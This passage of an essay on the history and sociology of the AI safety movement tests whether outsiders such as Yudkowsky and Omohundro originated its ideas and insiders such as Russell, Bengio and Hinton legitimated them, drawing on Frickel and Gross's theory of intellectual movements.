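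The last theory, Arthur's, explains the same event as the proposition but names different people as its cause. The two conflict less than they seem to, because many disciplines could begin with outsiders even if eminent people with complaints make movements more likely, as long as such people are rare. When Muehlhauser asked Frickel about research that followed the 2005 article, Frickel listed Arthur among the scholars who had extended its theory, in her case by giving a larger role to social movements outside the university.

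### Do outsiders originate and insiders legitimate?

A simple two-stage account combines these theories. Outsiders come up with an idea, and insiders later make it respectable. This fits the broad history of AI safety. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Omohundro published their main arguments between 2003 and 2008. Russell took up the cause in 2013, and Bengio and Hinton followed ten years later.

The two-stage account does worse when we trace each idea separately. Russell did take from Omohundro, a relative outsider, the argument that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to seek power. But Wiener was one of the most famous scientists in America when he warned in 1960 about machines that pursue a badly stated purpose. Russell developed the idea of learning people's preferences from their behaviour, and Hinton developed the argument about digital copies sharing what they learn. Neither man needed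 an outsider to think of his idea first. The account also obscures the difference between status and membership in the field, since Wiener was outside AI but had far higher status than most people in it.

It also doesn't explain why acceptance came when it did. Horvitz's panel of leading researchers considered the danger in 2009 and was not persuaded, although Yudkowsky's and Omohundro's main papers were already available. The biggest change between then and 2023 was in AI itself. If AI progress had stopped in 2010, insiders would probably still not agree with the outsiders.

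The outsiders built a community that sought out eminent researchers, including Bengio. Insiders gave AI safety legitimacy, but outsiders had worked for years to get it. That legitimacy was incomplete, because LeCun still rejected the argument and most AI researchers did not make safety their priority.

A harder problem is that the account describes only ideas that succeeded. Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology also had enthusiastic advocates but never gained the scientific backing that AI safety did. Their advocates' hostility to scientists in neighbouring fields may have held them back, but Yudkowsky had also criticised AI researchers harshly. The two-stage account gives no way to predict which outsiders' ideas insiders will adopt.

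The account would be more accurate if it included a stage between having an idea and having it accepted, in which people organise around the idea. This is the most important omission for Frickel and Gross, because their proposition is about that stage. Good had the idea of an intelligence explosion and even suggested an association, but no movement followed. The people who organised decades later mostly had less standing than he did, but they had advantages he lacked, including donors willing to pay for full-time work and an internet that let scattered people find one another.
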